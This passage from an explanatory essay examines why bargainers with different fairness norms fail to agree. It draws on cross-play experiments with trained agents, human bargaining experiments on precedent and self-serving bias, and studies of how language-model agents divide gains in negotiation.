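Here $d$ is the outcome when cooperation fails, and $w_{\text{best}}$ is the highest value of $w$ across the available outcomes. Matching on either B or S scores 1, because matching on B is the best outcome for a utilitarian and matching on S is the best for an inequity-averse agent. A permanent mismatch scores 0.

The score is generous because it is based on whichever norm rates each outcome highest. It also doesn't show what each agent got, so an outcome can score high even if one of the agents' norms would rank it poorly.

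### What happened in cross-play

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, agents from different runs usually cooperated. In the two bargaining games, cross-play scores were slightly below self-play scores when the agents shared a norm, and generally far below when they did not.

The draft gives the average payoffs per round for amTFT agents in the repeated $(4,1)/(2,2)$ game, over 40 training runs:

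| Pairing | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both utilitarian, trained together | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Both utilitarian, trained apart | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both inequity-averse, trained together | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Both inequity-averse, trained apart | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One of each, trained apart | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When the agents were trained separately, utilitarian pairs lost about 3 percent of their total payoff and inequity-averse pairs lost nothing. Mixed pairs lost their entire payoff because their norms differed, regardless of which player held which norm. The theory predicts this for a game in which the players must match.

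The standard obstacles to agreement cannot explain this failure. Each agent knew the other's rewards, neither could gain by abandoning a match, and they could have shared the benefit by alternating between B and S. They did not know each other's norms, but the utilitarian agent could not have used that information, because it had learned to cooperate only on B. The experiment therefore shows that agents with fixed norms can fail in this way, but not whether agents able to give way would choose to do so.

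Independently trained agents can coordinate well even in complicated settings. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) found that simulated drivers from five independent training runs did about as well with partners from other runs as with partners from their own. Drivers have to coordinate, but they usually care much less about which convention they share than bargainers care about how to divide a gain.

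The LOLA experiments give weaker evidence about norms. In the draft's small game, LOLA agents averaged $(2.69, 1.34)$ in self-play and $(1.30, 0.70)$ in cross-play. These payoffs imply that partners from the same run matched about 90 percent of the time and partners from different runs about 45 percent of the time. Most self-play results were close to $(4,1)$, $(3,1.5)$ or $(2,2)$, which the agents reached by always choosing B, alternating, or always choosing S, respectively. Separate runs settled on different ways to cooperate, although nobody had given the agents a view about fairness.

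The cross-play averages are almost the same as the mixed-equilibrium payoffs of $4/3$ and $2/3$. Most of these agents had learned orderly ways of cooperating in self-play, so the loss came from pairing agents that were trained separately. But Stastny and colleagues expect unmodified LOLA agents to fail in the symmetric version of the game too, where every impartial norm accepts a fair coin toss. The failure is therefore better evidence of a coordination problem than of a conflict between fairness norms.

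To compare LOLA agents with the same and different norms, Stastny and colleagues had to sort the runs by outcome after training. In the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game, nearly all the runs were close to egalitarian, and the "utilitarian" group consisted of the runs slightly closer to the utilitarian result. Pairing agents across the two groups produced little more failure than pairing them within a group, probably because the groups hardly differed.

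The researchers also discarded LOLA runs in which neither agent learned to collect coins, and amTFT runs in which agents trained to be utilitarian produced the egalitarian outcome in the small game. Discarding the amTFT runs made the comparison between norms cleaner, but it removed cases that would matter in practice. A company could ask for an agent that follows one norm, get one that follows another, and end up in a disagreement it had not chosen.

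All the experiments used two players and simple environments, and the amTFT experiments compared only two norms. The agents also shared an accurate model of the game, including each other's rewards. Real negotiators may disagree about the game or each other's rewards as well as about norms, so the experiments don't show how often bargaining would break down outside the laboratory or how much norms would contribute.

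### Mistaking a different norm for cheating

In the small game, amTFT agents with different norms don't punish each other. Suppose player 1 is utilitarian and expects both players to choose B. If player 2 chooses S, it gets 0 instead of 1. Player 1 counts a departure from the cooperative policy as cheating only if player 2 gains from it, so player 1 keeps choosing B. Player 2 keeps choosing S for the same reason, and both get 0 every round.

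Punishment does occur in the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game. An inequity-averse agent that benefits less from the Cooperation coin will sometimes take its own Disagreement coin to make the payoffs more equal. Its utilitarian partner finds that the agent gained more this way than it would have by always going for the Cooperation coin, so it treats the move as defection and punishes it by waiting instead of helping to collect coins.

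Punishing a cheater can work because a reward-maximizing cheater will learn or calculate that cheating doesn't increase its reward. But an agent with a fixed inequity-averse policy will go back to equalizing payoffs as soon as the punishment ends, and its partner may then punish it again. Stastny and colleagues argue that agents should treat disagreement over norms differently from defection.

The normalised scores for amTFT agents trained apart are:

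| Row agent's norm | Column agent: utilitarian | Column agent: inequity-averse | Column agent: can follow either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Can follow either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Pairs of agents with the same norm scored 0.82 or 0.95. Pairs with different norms scored 0.12 when the row agent was the utilitarian and 0.92 when it was the inequity-averse one. Stastny and colleagues do not explain this difference, which may result from the rules of the game.

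Suppose the row agent benefits more from the Cooperation coin. If it is utilitarian and its partner is inequity-averse, each holds the norm that favours itself. The partner takes extra coins, the row agent punishes it, and cooperation collapses. If they swap norms, the row agent is willing to let its partner have extra coins, but its utilitarian partner doesn't take them. Neither has anything to punish, so they can keep sharing the Cooperation coin. Likewise, the firms in the joint venture lost the whole deal only when each claimed the larger of its two possible shares.

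If this explanation is right, a disagreement about norms does serious damage in this game only when each side's norm favours that side. We would also expect this combination if companies choose norms that benefit them. The score of 0.92 is higher than the 0.82 for two utilitarians partly because it is calculated using whichever norm gives the outcome the higher value, so it doesn't show that the outcome was good under both norms.

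*Fairness over Equality* (2026) describes a related mistake in agents that compare their rewards with others'. When agents have different roles or abilities, one may earn less even when everyone cooperates fully. An agent that treats this gap as unfair may defect to reduce it. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, comparing rewards can make a defector look more cooperative than the partner it is exploiting.

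The proposed remedy, which resembles the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, is to measure each agent's reward against the range of rewards available to that agent before comparing it with other agents' rewards. This would correct the mistake among agents that adopt the measure, but they could still clash with agents that compare raw rewards, because the two groups would disagree about which gaps are unfair.

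### A ceiling on what cross-play can yield

An appendix to the 2021 study derives a limit on what agents with different norms can earn together. Suppose norm $w$ recommends the pair of policies $\pi^w = (\pi_1^w, \pi_2^w)$, norm $w'$ recommends $\pi^{w'}$, and both pairs are equilibria. Suppose also that player 1 follows $w$ and player 2 follows $w'$.

Since $\pi^{w'}$ is an equilibrium, player 1 can do no better against $\pi_2^{w'}$ than by playing $\pi_1^{w'}$. Playing $\pi_1^w$ instead therefore gives it at most the same value:

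$$V_1(\pi_1^w, \pi_2^{w'}) \le V_1(\pi^{w'}).$$

Since $\pi^w$ is also an equilibrium, the same reasoning applies to player 2:

$$V_2(\pi_1^w, \pi_2^{w'}) \le V_2(\pi^w).$$

Neither player can get more than it would if both followed its partner's norm. If each player holds the norm it prefers, each therefore gets at most the worse of its two equilibrium values. In the $(4,1)/(2,2)$ game, a utilitarian player 1 can get at most 2 and an egalitarian player 2 at most 1, which either could have secured by following its partner's norm.

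Stastny and colleagues state this limit without requiring each player to prefer its own norm, but it can fail if a player doesn't. Suppose we change the payoffs to $(3, 0.5)$ when player 1 chooses S and player 2 chooses B. Both matches are still equilibria, and player 1 gets 4 in one and 2 in the other. If player 1 is an egalitarian and player 2 a utilitarian, they reach the changed outcome. Player 1 then gets 3, which is more than in its worse equilibrium, although both players would still have done better by matching on B.

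Agents can also fall well below the ceiling. Suppose each agent follows its norm until the other departs from that norm once, then always chooses the action that most limits the other's payoff. Two agents with the same norm never trigger this punishment, so they look fully cooperative in self-play. Stastny and colleagues prove that, in a class of repeated games, two such agents with different norms eventually both switch to punishment permanently. A developer that tested an agent only in self-play could see excellent results without learning how it would treat a partner with a different norm.

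The inequality for player 2 also shows a drawback of flexibility. To do well with a partner that follows $w'$, player 1 might have to let it earn more than $V_2(\pi^w)$. A partner that had been following $w$ could then gain by switching to $w'$, so player 1's policy would no longer be part of an equilibrium under $w$.

### Agents that can switch norms

Stastny and colleagues built a flexible version of amTFT that accepts a set of norms instead of one. It starts with one norm and, if its partner seems to be following a different one, picks again at random from its set. It punishes only behaviour that it classes as real defection. In the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game, this raised the worst score from 0.12 to 0.91 when the row agent was flexible, and to 0.69 when the column agent was. The set of norms and the rule for switching were fixed in advance, and agents whose sets had no norm in common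 still failed to cooperate. A simpler procedure in the draft shows why developers might avoid flexibility even when it works. Two agents announce which norms they accept, and the procedure picks one at random from those they share. In the $(4,1)/(2,2)$ game, two fully flexible agents average 3 and 1.5. Player 1 can raise its payoff to 4 by accepting only the utilitarian norm, and player 2 can raise its payoff to 2 by accepting only the inequity-averse one, but if both do this, both get nothing. If they cared only about matching, neither would lose anything by accepting every norm.

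### Work since 2021

No replication of these cross-play experiments with deliberately mismatched norms seems to have been published. Researchers have continued to develop methods like LOLA, mainly so that they need less computation and scale to larger systems. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) replaces LOLA's calculation of the partner's next learning step with a simpler one. The method makes an agent more likely to choose mutually beneficial actions when its dealings with the partner have gone well. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) extends this method to language models that negotiate.

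Making cooperation more reliable within each training run does not necessarily reduce clashes between norms, because different runs can still settle on different divisions. Researchers may also miss the problem because of the games they choose. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) tests language-model agents on the Prisoner's Dilemma, Matching Pennies, Chicken and Stag Hunt. None of these is an asymmetric bargaining game in which reasonable norms favour different agreements.

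Other work compares norms by training all the agents in a group on the same one. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) trained groups of agents to keep a river clean so that apples would grow. Groups trained for proportional fairness, a goal closely related to Nash's product, collected more apples than groups trained to maximise the total. The utilitarian agents got stuck in specialised roles, while the fairness goal pushed agents to keep exploring when rewards became unequal. A developer that cared only about output could therefore still have a practical reason to prefer a fairness norm. But the agents in each group shared a goal, and the advantage might disappear when they interact with agents trained on a different one.

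*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory tests for language models, scores outcomes by utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash welfare. The same outcomes score highest on all three measures in 90 percent of its scenarios, and the exceptions are all versions of Chicken. In those games, mutual cooperation often has the same utilitarian score as an outcome in which one player gives way, but it alone scores highest on the other two measures. When this happens, a utilitarian could accept the egalitarian's choice without lowering utilitarian welfare.

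## Evidence from people: laboratory bargaining and pay disputes

Stastny and colleagues could give an artificial agent a norm and know that it would keep to it, but people bring their own ideas of fairness and can change their minds when a deal is about to fail. Economists instead give people bargaining problems with known payoffs and at least two divisions that a reasonable person could call fair. They record what people ask for and how many pairs end up with nothing.

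### Equal chances or equal money

In the late 1970s, Alvin Roth and several co-authors began asking pairs of people to divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1 percent chance of winning a prize, and the two players' prizes could differ. If the players didn't agree in time, neither got anything.

Suppose the first player's prize is $20 and the second player's is $5. If they take 50 tickets each, they have the same chance of winning, but the first can expect $10 on average and the second only $2.50. To make their expected winnings equal, the first must take 20 tickets and the second 80, which gives each an expected $4. Nash's rule ignores the units of the payoffs, so it gives a 50/50 split whatever the prizes are. The case for the 20/80 split, however, depends on comparing one player's dollars with the other's.

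Isoni and colleagues review two experiments in which players bargained over lottery tickets. Roth and Malouf found in 1979 that players usually split the tickets equally when each knew only their own prize, but often equalised expected winnings when both knew both prizes. In 1982 Roth and Murnighan varied who knew what. Agreements stayed near 50/50 whenever the player with the smaller prize did not know both prizes, and otherwise moved towards equal winnings. So players with the larger prize seldom gave up tickets to equalise winnings when they alone knew that the prizes differed, and those with the smaller prize had to argue for it. Dezső, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015), in *The pernicious role of asymmetric history in negotiations*, note that players with the smaller prize did so in their messages once they knew both prizes.

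These results show that information changed the terms people agreed on, but not that it made agreement less likely, because players can move from one fair division to another without failing to agree more often. A 1993 experiment by Camerer and Loewenstein, which Dezső and colleagues describe, gives more direct evidence. Pairs of buyers and sellers negotiated a sale, each person knowing only their own reservation price (the worst price they would accept), and every pair reached a deal. The experimenters then revealed both reservation prices and had the same pairs negotiate the same sale again, and a significant proportion failed to reach a deal.

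More information therefore came with more disagreement, but the pairs had also bargained with each other before. Camerer and Loewenstein thought that people who had done badly in the first sale tried to recover their losses in the second, while those who had done well saw the first sale as irrelevant. If so, the disclosure mattered because it showed which of them had done better in the first sale.

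Dezső and colleagues tested whether the way people had divided earlier earnings affected their later bargaining, using 196 pairs in Budapest. Each pair first earned money by answering quiz questions. In some pairs the players split this money equally, and in others the player with more correct answers took everything. They then answered more questions and bargained over the new earnings without learning who had contributed more. Players with an unequal history reached agreement less often than those with an equal one when they bargained with their original partner, but not when the experimenters matched losers with winners from other pairs.

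Both players in these pairs knew what had happened and how much money was available, but they apparently disagreed about whether the past should count, as A and B disagreed about where a fair division of the territory should start. The losers' restraint towards other winners suggests that they wanted compensation rather than just more money, although they may also have expected a stranger to refuse. Holding out was fairly cheap in this experiment. The players had two chances to make compatible demands. If they failed both times, they lost a fifth of the money and divided the rest at random, so each could expect 40 percent of the total, compared with 50 percent from an equal split.

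### Salaries that the budget no longer covers

People often enter bargaining with claims that could once be met but no longer can. In 2002 and 2003, United Airlines negotiated pay cuts with its unions to avoid bankruptcy. The cuts ranged from 9 percent for flight attendants to 29 percent for pilots, so the groups' shares of total pay changed. *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims* (Gächter and Riedl, 2003) uses this case to introduce a laboratory version of the problem.

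Ninety students in Vienna were paired up to play department heads in an imaginary firm. The firm had always divided a salary budget of 2,490 points by giving 1,660 to the better performer and 830 to the other, and a general knowledge quiz determined who was the better performer. The players then rolled dice, and with a probability of 11/12 the budget shrank to 2,050 points (worth about €15), 440 less than the total of the old salaries. Each pair had 15 minutes to agree on a new division by exchanging offers and messages over a computer network, and got nothing if they failed. Neither player had a legal or strategic advantage.

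An equal split would give each player 1,025 points, while a split in proportion to the old salaries would give the quiz winner 1,367 and the loser 683. Before bargaining, each player privately told the experimenters what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. On average, quiz winners thought they should get 64.0 percent, and losers thought the winners should get 61.6 percent. The losers therefore largely accepted proportional division, even though it gave them less than an equal split. But in 23 of the 45 pairs, the two players' ideas of a fair share added up to more than the budget.

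One pair kept its old salaries and bargained only hypothetically. Of the other 44 pairs, seven (16 percent) failed to agree, which Gächter and Riedl describe as in line with earlier bargaining experiments. On average, the players' ideas of the winner's fair share differed by 4.8 percentage points in the pairs that failed and by 2.0 points in the pairs that agreed. With so few failures, this difference could easily be due to chance.

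Differences over fairness had a clearer effect on how people bargained. Pairs with compatible ideas of fairness took an average of 435 seconds to reach a deal, while pairs with incompatible ideas took 737. Players who were further apart on fairness also made smaller and later concessions. Pairs that failed had opened with offers 27.6 points apart, compared with 13.7 points for pairs that succeeded. Gächter and Riedl infer that views of fairness contributed to failure indirectly, by shaping the offers and concessions. That is plausible, but stubbornness could also explain the pattern, since a stubborn person might claim a larger fair share, open with a higher demand and refuse to move. And since many pairs settled only in the last minute, some of the seven that failed may simply have misjudged the deadline.

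### A precedent against an equal split

Bolton and Karagözoğlu (2016), in *On the influence of hard leverage in a soft leverage bargaining game*, used a similar story with a larger gap between the two fair points. In the story, the better performer had received 75 percent of the salaries in previous years, and a quiz again decided who the better performer was. That person could appeal to precedent, and the other could ask for an equal split. Bolton and Karagözoğlu call such appeals soft leverage because they work only if the other side finds them convincing. They studied what happens when one side also has hard leverage, meaning the power to make a binding final offer.

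They divided 86 pairs of students at Pennsylvania State University into three groups:

| Bargaining rules | Pairs | Failed | Better performer's average share in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes of free bargaining | 29 | 1 | 55% |
| The same, but the better performer may make a final offer at any time | 29 | 0 | 60% |
| A single final offer, with no discussion | 28 | 2 | 64% |

The power to commit changed the division but did not cause many deals to fail. Only three of the 29 players who could make a final offer did so, and their partners accepted all three. The possibility alone improved the terms, because the weaker performers replied to opening offers with larger concessions. The power to commit had little effect on players' ideas of fairness. In every group, better performers said they deserved about two thirds of the money, while their partners thought they deserved between 56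 and 59 percent.

Most deals fell between the two fair points. Bolton and Karagözoğlu explain this with a model with two types of bargainer. Compromising bargainers accept any division that gives them at least as much as the other side's favourite principle would, while non-compromising bargainers accept nothing below what their own principle gives them. If one person in ten is non-compromising, only one pair in a hundred consists of two non-compromising bargainers, and all the other pairs can find a deal in free bargaining. In the experiments by Stastny and colleagues, every fixed-norm agent was non-compromising, so whenever norms clashed, neither side would compromise.

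The fairness-preference model also predicts this low failure rate at the average weights Birkeland and Tungodden report, since fair shares of 75 and 50 percent then leave plenty of room for a deal. More surprisingly, failures were rarer here than in Vienna, although average views of fairness were further apart. In the group that bargained freely, the gap was 9 percentage points and one pair in 29 failed. In Vienna, the gap was about 2.5 points and seven pairs in 44 failed. The numbers are small and the experiments differed in several ways, but the results give no sign that the size of a disagreement over fairness by itself determines whether talks fail.

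A recognised reason for an unequal division may even prevent some bargaining failures. Bolton and Karagözoğlu compare their third group with an earlier experiment by List and Cherry, in which people also earned their roles but had no precedent for an unequal split. Responders in the earlier experiment rejected between 31 and 44 percent of demands for more than half, depending on the version. In the third group, which had such a precedent, responders rejected only 7 percent of offers, even though proposers asked for an average of 65 percent of the money.

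### Equality against a larger total

In the $(4,1)/(2,2)$ game, the unequal deal has the larger total, and the player who gains more from it can't compensate the other with a side payment. Isoni and colleagues knew of no experiment in which people played a simple matching game without talking and one player did better under the deal with the larger total while the other did better under the more equal deal. Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2015), in *Focality and Efficiency-Equality Tradeoffs in Bargaining*, studied similar choices among people who could talk. Their 112 subjects at the University of East Anglia each played 22 games with changing partners. In each game, the two players saw a short list of possible payoffs and had two minutes to exchange messages and click on the same item. If they didn't, neither earned anything from that game.

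Three of the games show how the results varied. The last column contains the pairs that settled on neither sort of deal:

| Available payoffs | Chose the equal deal | Chose an unequal deal | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 50) or (40, 120) | 32% | 59% | about 9% |
| (40, 70), (50, 50) or (70, 40) | 71% | 27% | about 2% |
| (40, 240), (50, 50) or (240, 40) | 36% | 51% | about 13% |

The first game is the closest human counterpart to the $(4,1)/(2,2)$ game. An egalitarian should choose (50, 50), while the other three principles favour (40, 120) if the players can't use lotteries. Most pairs chose the larger total, but about a third chose the equal split. Only about one pair in eleven failed to agree, whereas trained agents with different norms failed every time in their version. The people could talk and change their minds. Many pairs may also have wanted the same thing from the start, since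 nobody assigned them opposing principles.

The third game had the highest failure rate, but a clash of principles is not the most likely reason, because two people who both want the largest total can still argue about which of them should get 240. The first game had only one unequal deal, so its failures are more likely to come from a clash between equality and efficiency, although some of those players may just have been holding out for more money.

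When people can't talk, they often fail to match even if they don't disagree on principle. Isoni and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment by Cooper and co-authors with two possible matches, one worth 600 points to the first player and 200 to the second, and the other worth the reverse. When the players chose simultaneously without communicating, they reached the first player's favourite match only 19 percent of the time. When the first player could send a non-binding message beforehand, they reached it 96 percent of the time. Almost all the second players accepted a quarter of the total, although they could have insisted on more.

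Galeotti and colleagues also found that, in most games, people chose an equal deal less often when one of the two unequal deals on either side of it was removed. This violates the condition in Nash's theory that removing an option the players did not choose should not change their choice. When (40, 120) and (120, 40) are both available, choosing (50, 50) avoids deciding who gets the better deal, an advantage it loses if only one of them is available. Some people who choose an equal division are therefore looking for a compromise, and counting everyone who chooses one as an egalitarian would overestimate how many people would insist on equality.

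### Choosing a rule before knowing whom it favours

None of these experiments compares people who share a principle with people who don't, as Stastny and colleagues did with trained agents. *When Norms are Abandoned*, a preprint by Pham, Jiang and Kamijo (2025), comes closer. In it, 114 students first chose one of three rules for dividing money from a joint investment. They then did a task that determined how much each invested, with the better performer in each pair investing more. If a pair later failed to agree, each student got their own investment back.

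Suppose one player invests 400, the other invests 100, and the investment returns 2,000. The rules give:

| Rule | Larger investor | Smaller investor |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division of the whole sum | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Equal gains on top of each investment | 1,150 | 850 |
| Division in proportion to investment | 1,600 | 400 |

Forty percent of the students chose equal gains, 35 percent chose proportional division and 25 percent chose equal division. They then played eight rounds with changing partners. Partners who had chosen the same rule could each follow it or reopen the question, while those who had chosen different rules had to bargain.

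Pairs who had chosen the same rule often bargained anyway. The students chose their rules before they knew whom the rules would favor, and they stuck to them 74 percent of the time. But either player could reopen the division, so 48 percent of the pairs with a shared rule ended up bargaining. The players who reopened it were mostly those whose rule now worked against them. Among pairs that had both chosen proportional division, the smaller investor was responsible in 42 of 43 cases. Nearly nine in ten players who had chosen this rule and then invested only 100 abandoned it, while nobody who invested 500 or 600 did.

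Among players who had chosen equal division, only larger investors abandoned it, including two thirds of those who invested 600. This is weaker evidence of self-interest, because an equal split could leave a player who invested 600 worse off than no deal. The investment returned between 1,000 and 2,000. When it returned less than 1,200, half was less than the 600 the player would get back after a breakdown, so refusing an equal split required no change of principle.

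Pham and colleagues do not compare the failure rates of pairs who had chosen the same rule and pairs who had chosen different ones. That comparison would be the nearest human equivalent of the cross-play experiments, and anyone could attempt it because the data are public. It would need care, because pairs with the same rule bargained only if someone had rejected it, so the same-rule pairs who bargained were unusually contentious.

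Pairs that had to name their demands simultaneously and in silence earned 77 percent of the available money, including rounds in which they followed a shared rule. A minute of messages beforehand raised this to 91 percent, and three minutes of free bargaining raised it to 95 percent. Whatever rule the players had started with, their demands and deals were most often closest to the equal-gains rule. This rule lies between the other two, so it may have appealed to players as a compromise. The Nash, egalitarian and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules also all recommend the same division here, so it is hard to tell whether players were compromising or had moved to a principle they found more convincing.

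### Whether the principle or the advantage came first

Self-serving bias is the main alternative to the explanation that people fail to agree because they hold different principles. A person with this bias comes to believe, without noticing it, that the fair outcome is the one that benefits him. Two such people end up with incompatible ideas of fairness because their interests are opposed. If this explanation is right, a mediator hoping to prevent the dispute would need to reach them before they knew which side they were on.

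In 1995 Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer ran an experiment that varied when people learned their roles in a dispute. Pairs read the same account of a lawsuit and then tried to settle it. Some pairs knew before reading who would represent the plaintiff and who the defendant, while others found out only afterwards. Those who knew their roles first were less likely to settle. Because the experimenters decided when each pair learned its roles, people's earlier principles could not explain the difference. Knowing one's role apparently affects how one weighs the facts while reading them.

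It is less clear from the experiment whether the disagreement was about fairness. A court decides any lawsuit that doesn't settle, so each side's willingness to settle depends partly on what it expects the court to do. Two people who agree on every principle can read the same facts, each overestimate how well they would do in court, and refuse to settle. This resembles Fearon's mutual optimism, except that neither side knows anything the other doesn't.

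In 1996, Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein looked for a similar effect in real disputes over teachers' pay. Unions and school boards often argue by comparing their district with others, and the two sides chose different districts. Suppose that some neighbouring districts pay their teachers $52,000 and others pay $48,000. A union that uses the first group will ask for $4,000 more than a board that uses the second will offer. Both may sincerely believe that teachers should earn what teachers in similar places earn, but sharing that principle would not end the dispute unless they also agreed on which districts to compare.

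Dezső and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that people who interpret the same information differently find it harder to agree. The field study has the advantage of using professionals with real salaries at stake, but nobody assigned the lists of districts at random. A union and a board that already distrusted each other might have chosen more extreme comparisons and also been less likely to reach agreement. Either side might also have chosen its list as a tactic, knowing that a more neutral one would be fairer.

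Researchers do not always find a strong self-serving bias. In Vienna, quiz winners' and losers' ideas of the winner's fair share differed by only about 2.5 percentage points, which Gächter and Riedl call surprisingly little. Bolton and Karagözoğlu later listed this result among the findings of self-serving bias, but Dezső and colleagues list it among the studies that found none. The bias was larger in Bolton and Karagözoğlu's own experiment, at 7 to 10 points, but even there most of the weaker performers thought their partners deserved more than half.

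Gächter and Riedl also asked another 22 pairs for their views of fairness before the quiz, when nobody knew who would win. Future winners and losers gave almost the same answers, and these answers did not predict their opening offers, their concessions or the final division. In the main experiment, where people answered after learning their roles, the answers predicted all three. Gächter and Riedl suggest that people become committed to a view of fairness only once they know what it means for them. A simpler possibility is that people who know their roles report what they hope or expect to get, which would be related to what they then ask for.

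Five of the 22 pairs (23 percent) in this second group failed to agree, compared with 16 percent in the main experiment. The difference could be chance. It doesn't contradict the lawsuit experiment, because these people also learned their roles before bargaining and had time to revise their views. In addition, they had only a quiz result to interpret, while a legal case has many facts for each side to emphasise.

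To tell whether people hold a principle sincerely or adopt it for advantage, we can look at those who would get less under it. Quiz losers in Vienna sent 28 messages that appealed to fairness or entitlement, and in 13 of them they argued that the better performer should get more. They usually proposed a smaller difference in shares than the winners did, so they were still bargaining for as much as they could get within that principle. But people who cared only about their own share would have had no reason to bring up performance.

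On average, the players in Vienna who made the first offer asked for more than they privately thought was fair. Winners thought 66.7 percent was fair for them and asked for 71.6 percent, while losers thought they should get 38.9 percent and asked for 47.6 percent. The opening demands therefore added up to about 119 percent of the money, and the private views added up to about 106 percent. If the private answers were honest, roughly two thirds of the opening demands' excess over 100 percent was bargaining tactics, and the rest was a difference over fairness.

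A third sort of evidence comes from changing a person's position while keeping the principle the same. Many of the students who had chosen proportional division abandoned it when they turned out to be the smaller investor, which suggests that they did not hold it firmly. They may still have been sincere when they chose it, believing in the rule in general and then finding its result unfair in their own case, as people sometimes do with principles that have never worked against them.

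### When experience replaces a norm

*Focal Points and Bargaining* (Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues, 1993) provides the strongest case against treating fairness norms as fixed. The researchers trained groups of 12 people to follow one of four division principles, then watched whether the groups kept to it. Players simultaneously demanded lottery tickets, and each ticket added one percentage point to their chance of winning $10. They first played ten practice rounds against computer opponents that gradually moved towards the chosen principle, then 40 rounds against each other. They changed partners after every round and spent half the time in each role.

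Four groups started from each principle:

| Principle | Player 1's tickets | Player 2's tickets | Product | Did groups stay near it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 4.1 | 4.1 | 16.8 | No |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 6.8 | 3.4 | 23.1 | Yes |
| Nash | 8.4 | 2.9 | 24.4 | Yes |
| Utilitarian | 9.9 | 2.1 | 20.8 | No |

In an ordinary demand game, any of these divisions would be an equilibrium, because a player who asks for slightly more gets nothing. Binmore and colleagues blurred the boundary, so that demands slightly above the limit still succeeded with some probability $p(x_1, x_2)$. Player 1 now gains by asking for more until the extra tickets no longer make up for the added risk. The best demand $x_1$ maximises $x_1 p$, and player 2's best demand maximises $x_2 p$. At an equilibrium both conditions hold:

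$$p + x_1\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_1} = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad p + x_2\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_2} = 0,$$

$$\text{so} \quad x_1\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_1} = x_2\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_2}.$$

A 1 percent increase in either player's demand must therefore add the same risk. When the blurred strip is narrow, this happens only close to Nash's division, which has the largest product. At the egalitarian division, player 1 could gain 66 percent by moving to the Kalai-Smorodinsky division, while player 2 would lose only 17 percent, so player 1 had more to gain from raising its demand. The groups moved in that direction. Because players could ask only for multiples of a tenth of a ticket, the game had a small cluster of exact equilibria instead of one, including the Kalai-Smorodinsky division.

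The median players ended up at or very near an equilibrium, even though their incentives to move there were often worth a penny or less. An on-screen display showed players which demand would have done best against their potential partners' last choices. Removing this information made little difference in the one condition where Binmore and colleagues tried it. They conclude that researchers can't explain bargaining by fairness norms alone and must also consider strategy.

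This is good evidence that people can abandon a norm when they have many chances to see that another demand pays better, but weaker evidence about people who already hold opposing principles. The players had learned their norm from a computer a few minutes earlier, and everyone in a group had learned the same one. They also switched roles, so they could recover as player 1 whatever they lost as player 2. A union and a school board never switch roles, and they negotiate too rarely to discover by small adjustments what the other side will accept.

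After the last round, Binmore and colleagues asked the players what they considered fair. Each group's median answer was close to the division it had ended up with, whichever principle it had started from. Repeated bargaining may therefore shape people's sense of fairness as well as reflect it, which would explain how communities with different histories could sincerely regard different divisions as fair. This possibility also makes it harder to interpret what people say about fairness after a negotiation. In the Vienna experiments, people answered before they bargained, so the outcome could not have changed their answers, although the outcome they expected could have.

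## Evidence from language-model agents

Language-model agents can acquire a fairness norm from their training or from their prompt, the written instructions they work from. Developers train the models on human writing, which contains many arguments about fair shares, and whoever deploys an agent can add a goal or principle to its prompt. Two companies could therefore deploy negotiating agents with different fairness norms without having chosen either norm.

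Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give good evidence that models divide gains differently, but very little evidence that they insist on their own divisions.

### Habits of division

The clearest differences come from *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), in which a buyer and a seller bargained over the quantity and payment in a supply contract. Neither received anything if they failed to agree within ten rounds. The study tested three models each from OpenAI (GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini), Google (Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-3-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash) and Alibaba (Qwen3-Max, Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-14B). When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, buyers received on average 40 percent of the gain from the deal with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's.

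These habits are consistent, but they don't look much like principles. With Qwen3-Max on both sides, the buyer took 91 percent, and it is hard to think of a fairness norm that favours buyers so heavily. The models also changed their divisions when the incentives changed. Liang and Xu told both agents how quickly each side's payoff would shrink with delay. When delay hurt the buyer far more, the buyer received 40 percent, while economic theory predicts about 13 percent. When delay hurt the seller far more, the buyer received 71 percent, while theory predicts about 91 percent. All nine models stayed closer to an even split than theory predicts, which could reflect a mild preference for equality or a rough calculation that adjusts in the right direction but too little.

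The prices models propose and agree on are also regular in some ways and arbitrary in others. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In one experiment they varied the gap between the seller's cost and the most the buyer would pay. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet played itself, the seller did better if the gap was below about 50 and the buyer did better if it was larger. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the change came at about 65. A norm of equal gains would not explain this pattern. In a related experiment, sellers' opening prices clustered at 50 and other multiples of 5, whatever the item had cost them, so some of these divisions may come from a habit of choosing familiar numbers.

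Even an equal split can be a habit of this kind. Equal quantities give equal payoffs only when both sides value the resource equally. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) reports that two agents asked for identical quantities of a shared resource in 15.9 percent of rounds with Sonnet 4.5, 12.7 percent with Qwen 3.5 Flash and 10.7 percent with GPT-5 Mini. Almost half of these equal splits coincided with outcomes worse than the agents could have reached, because their projects needed different amounts.

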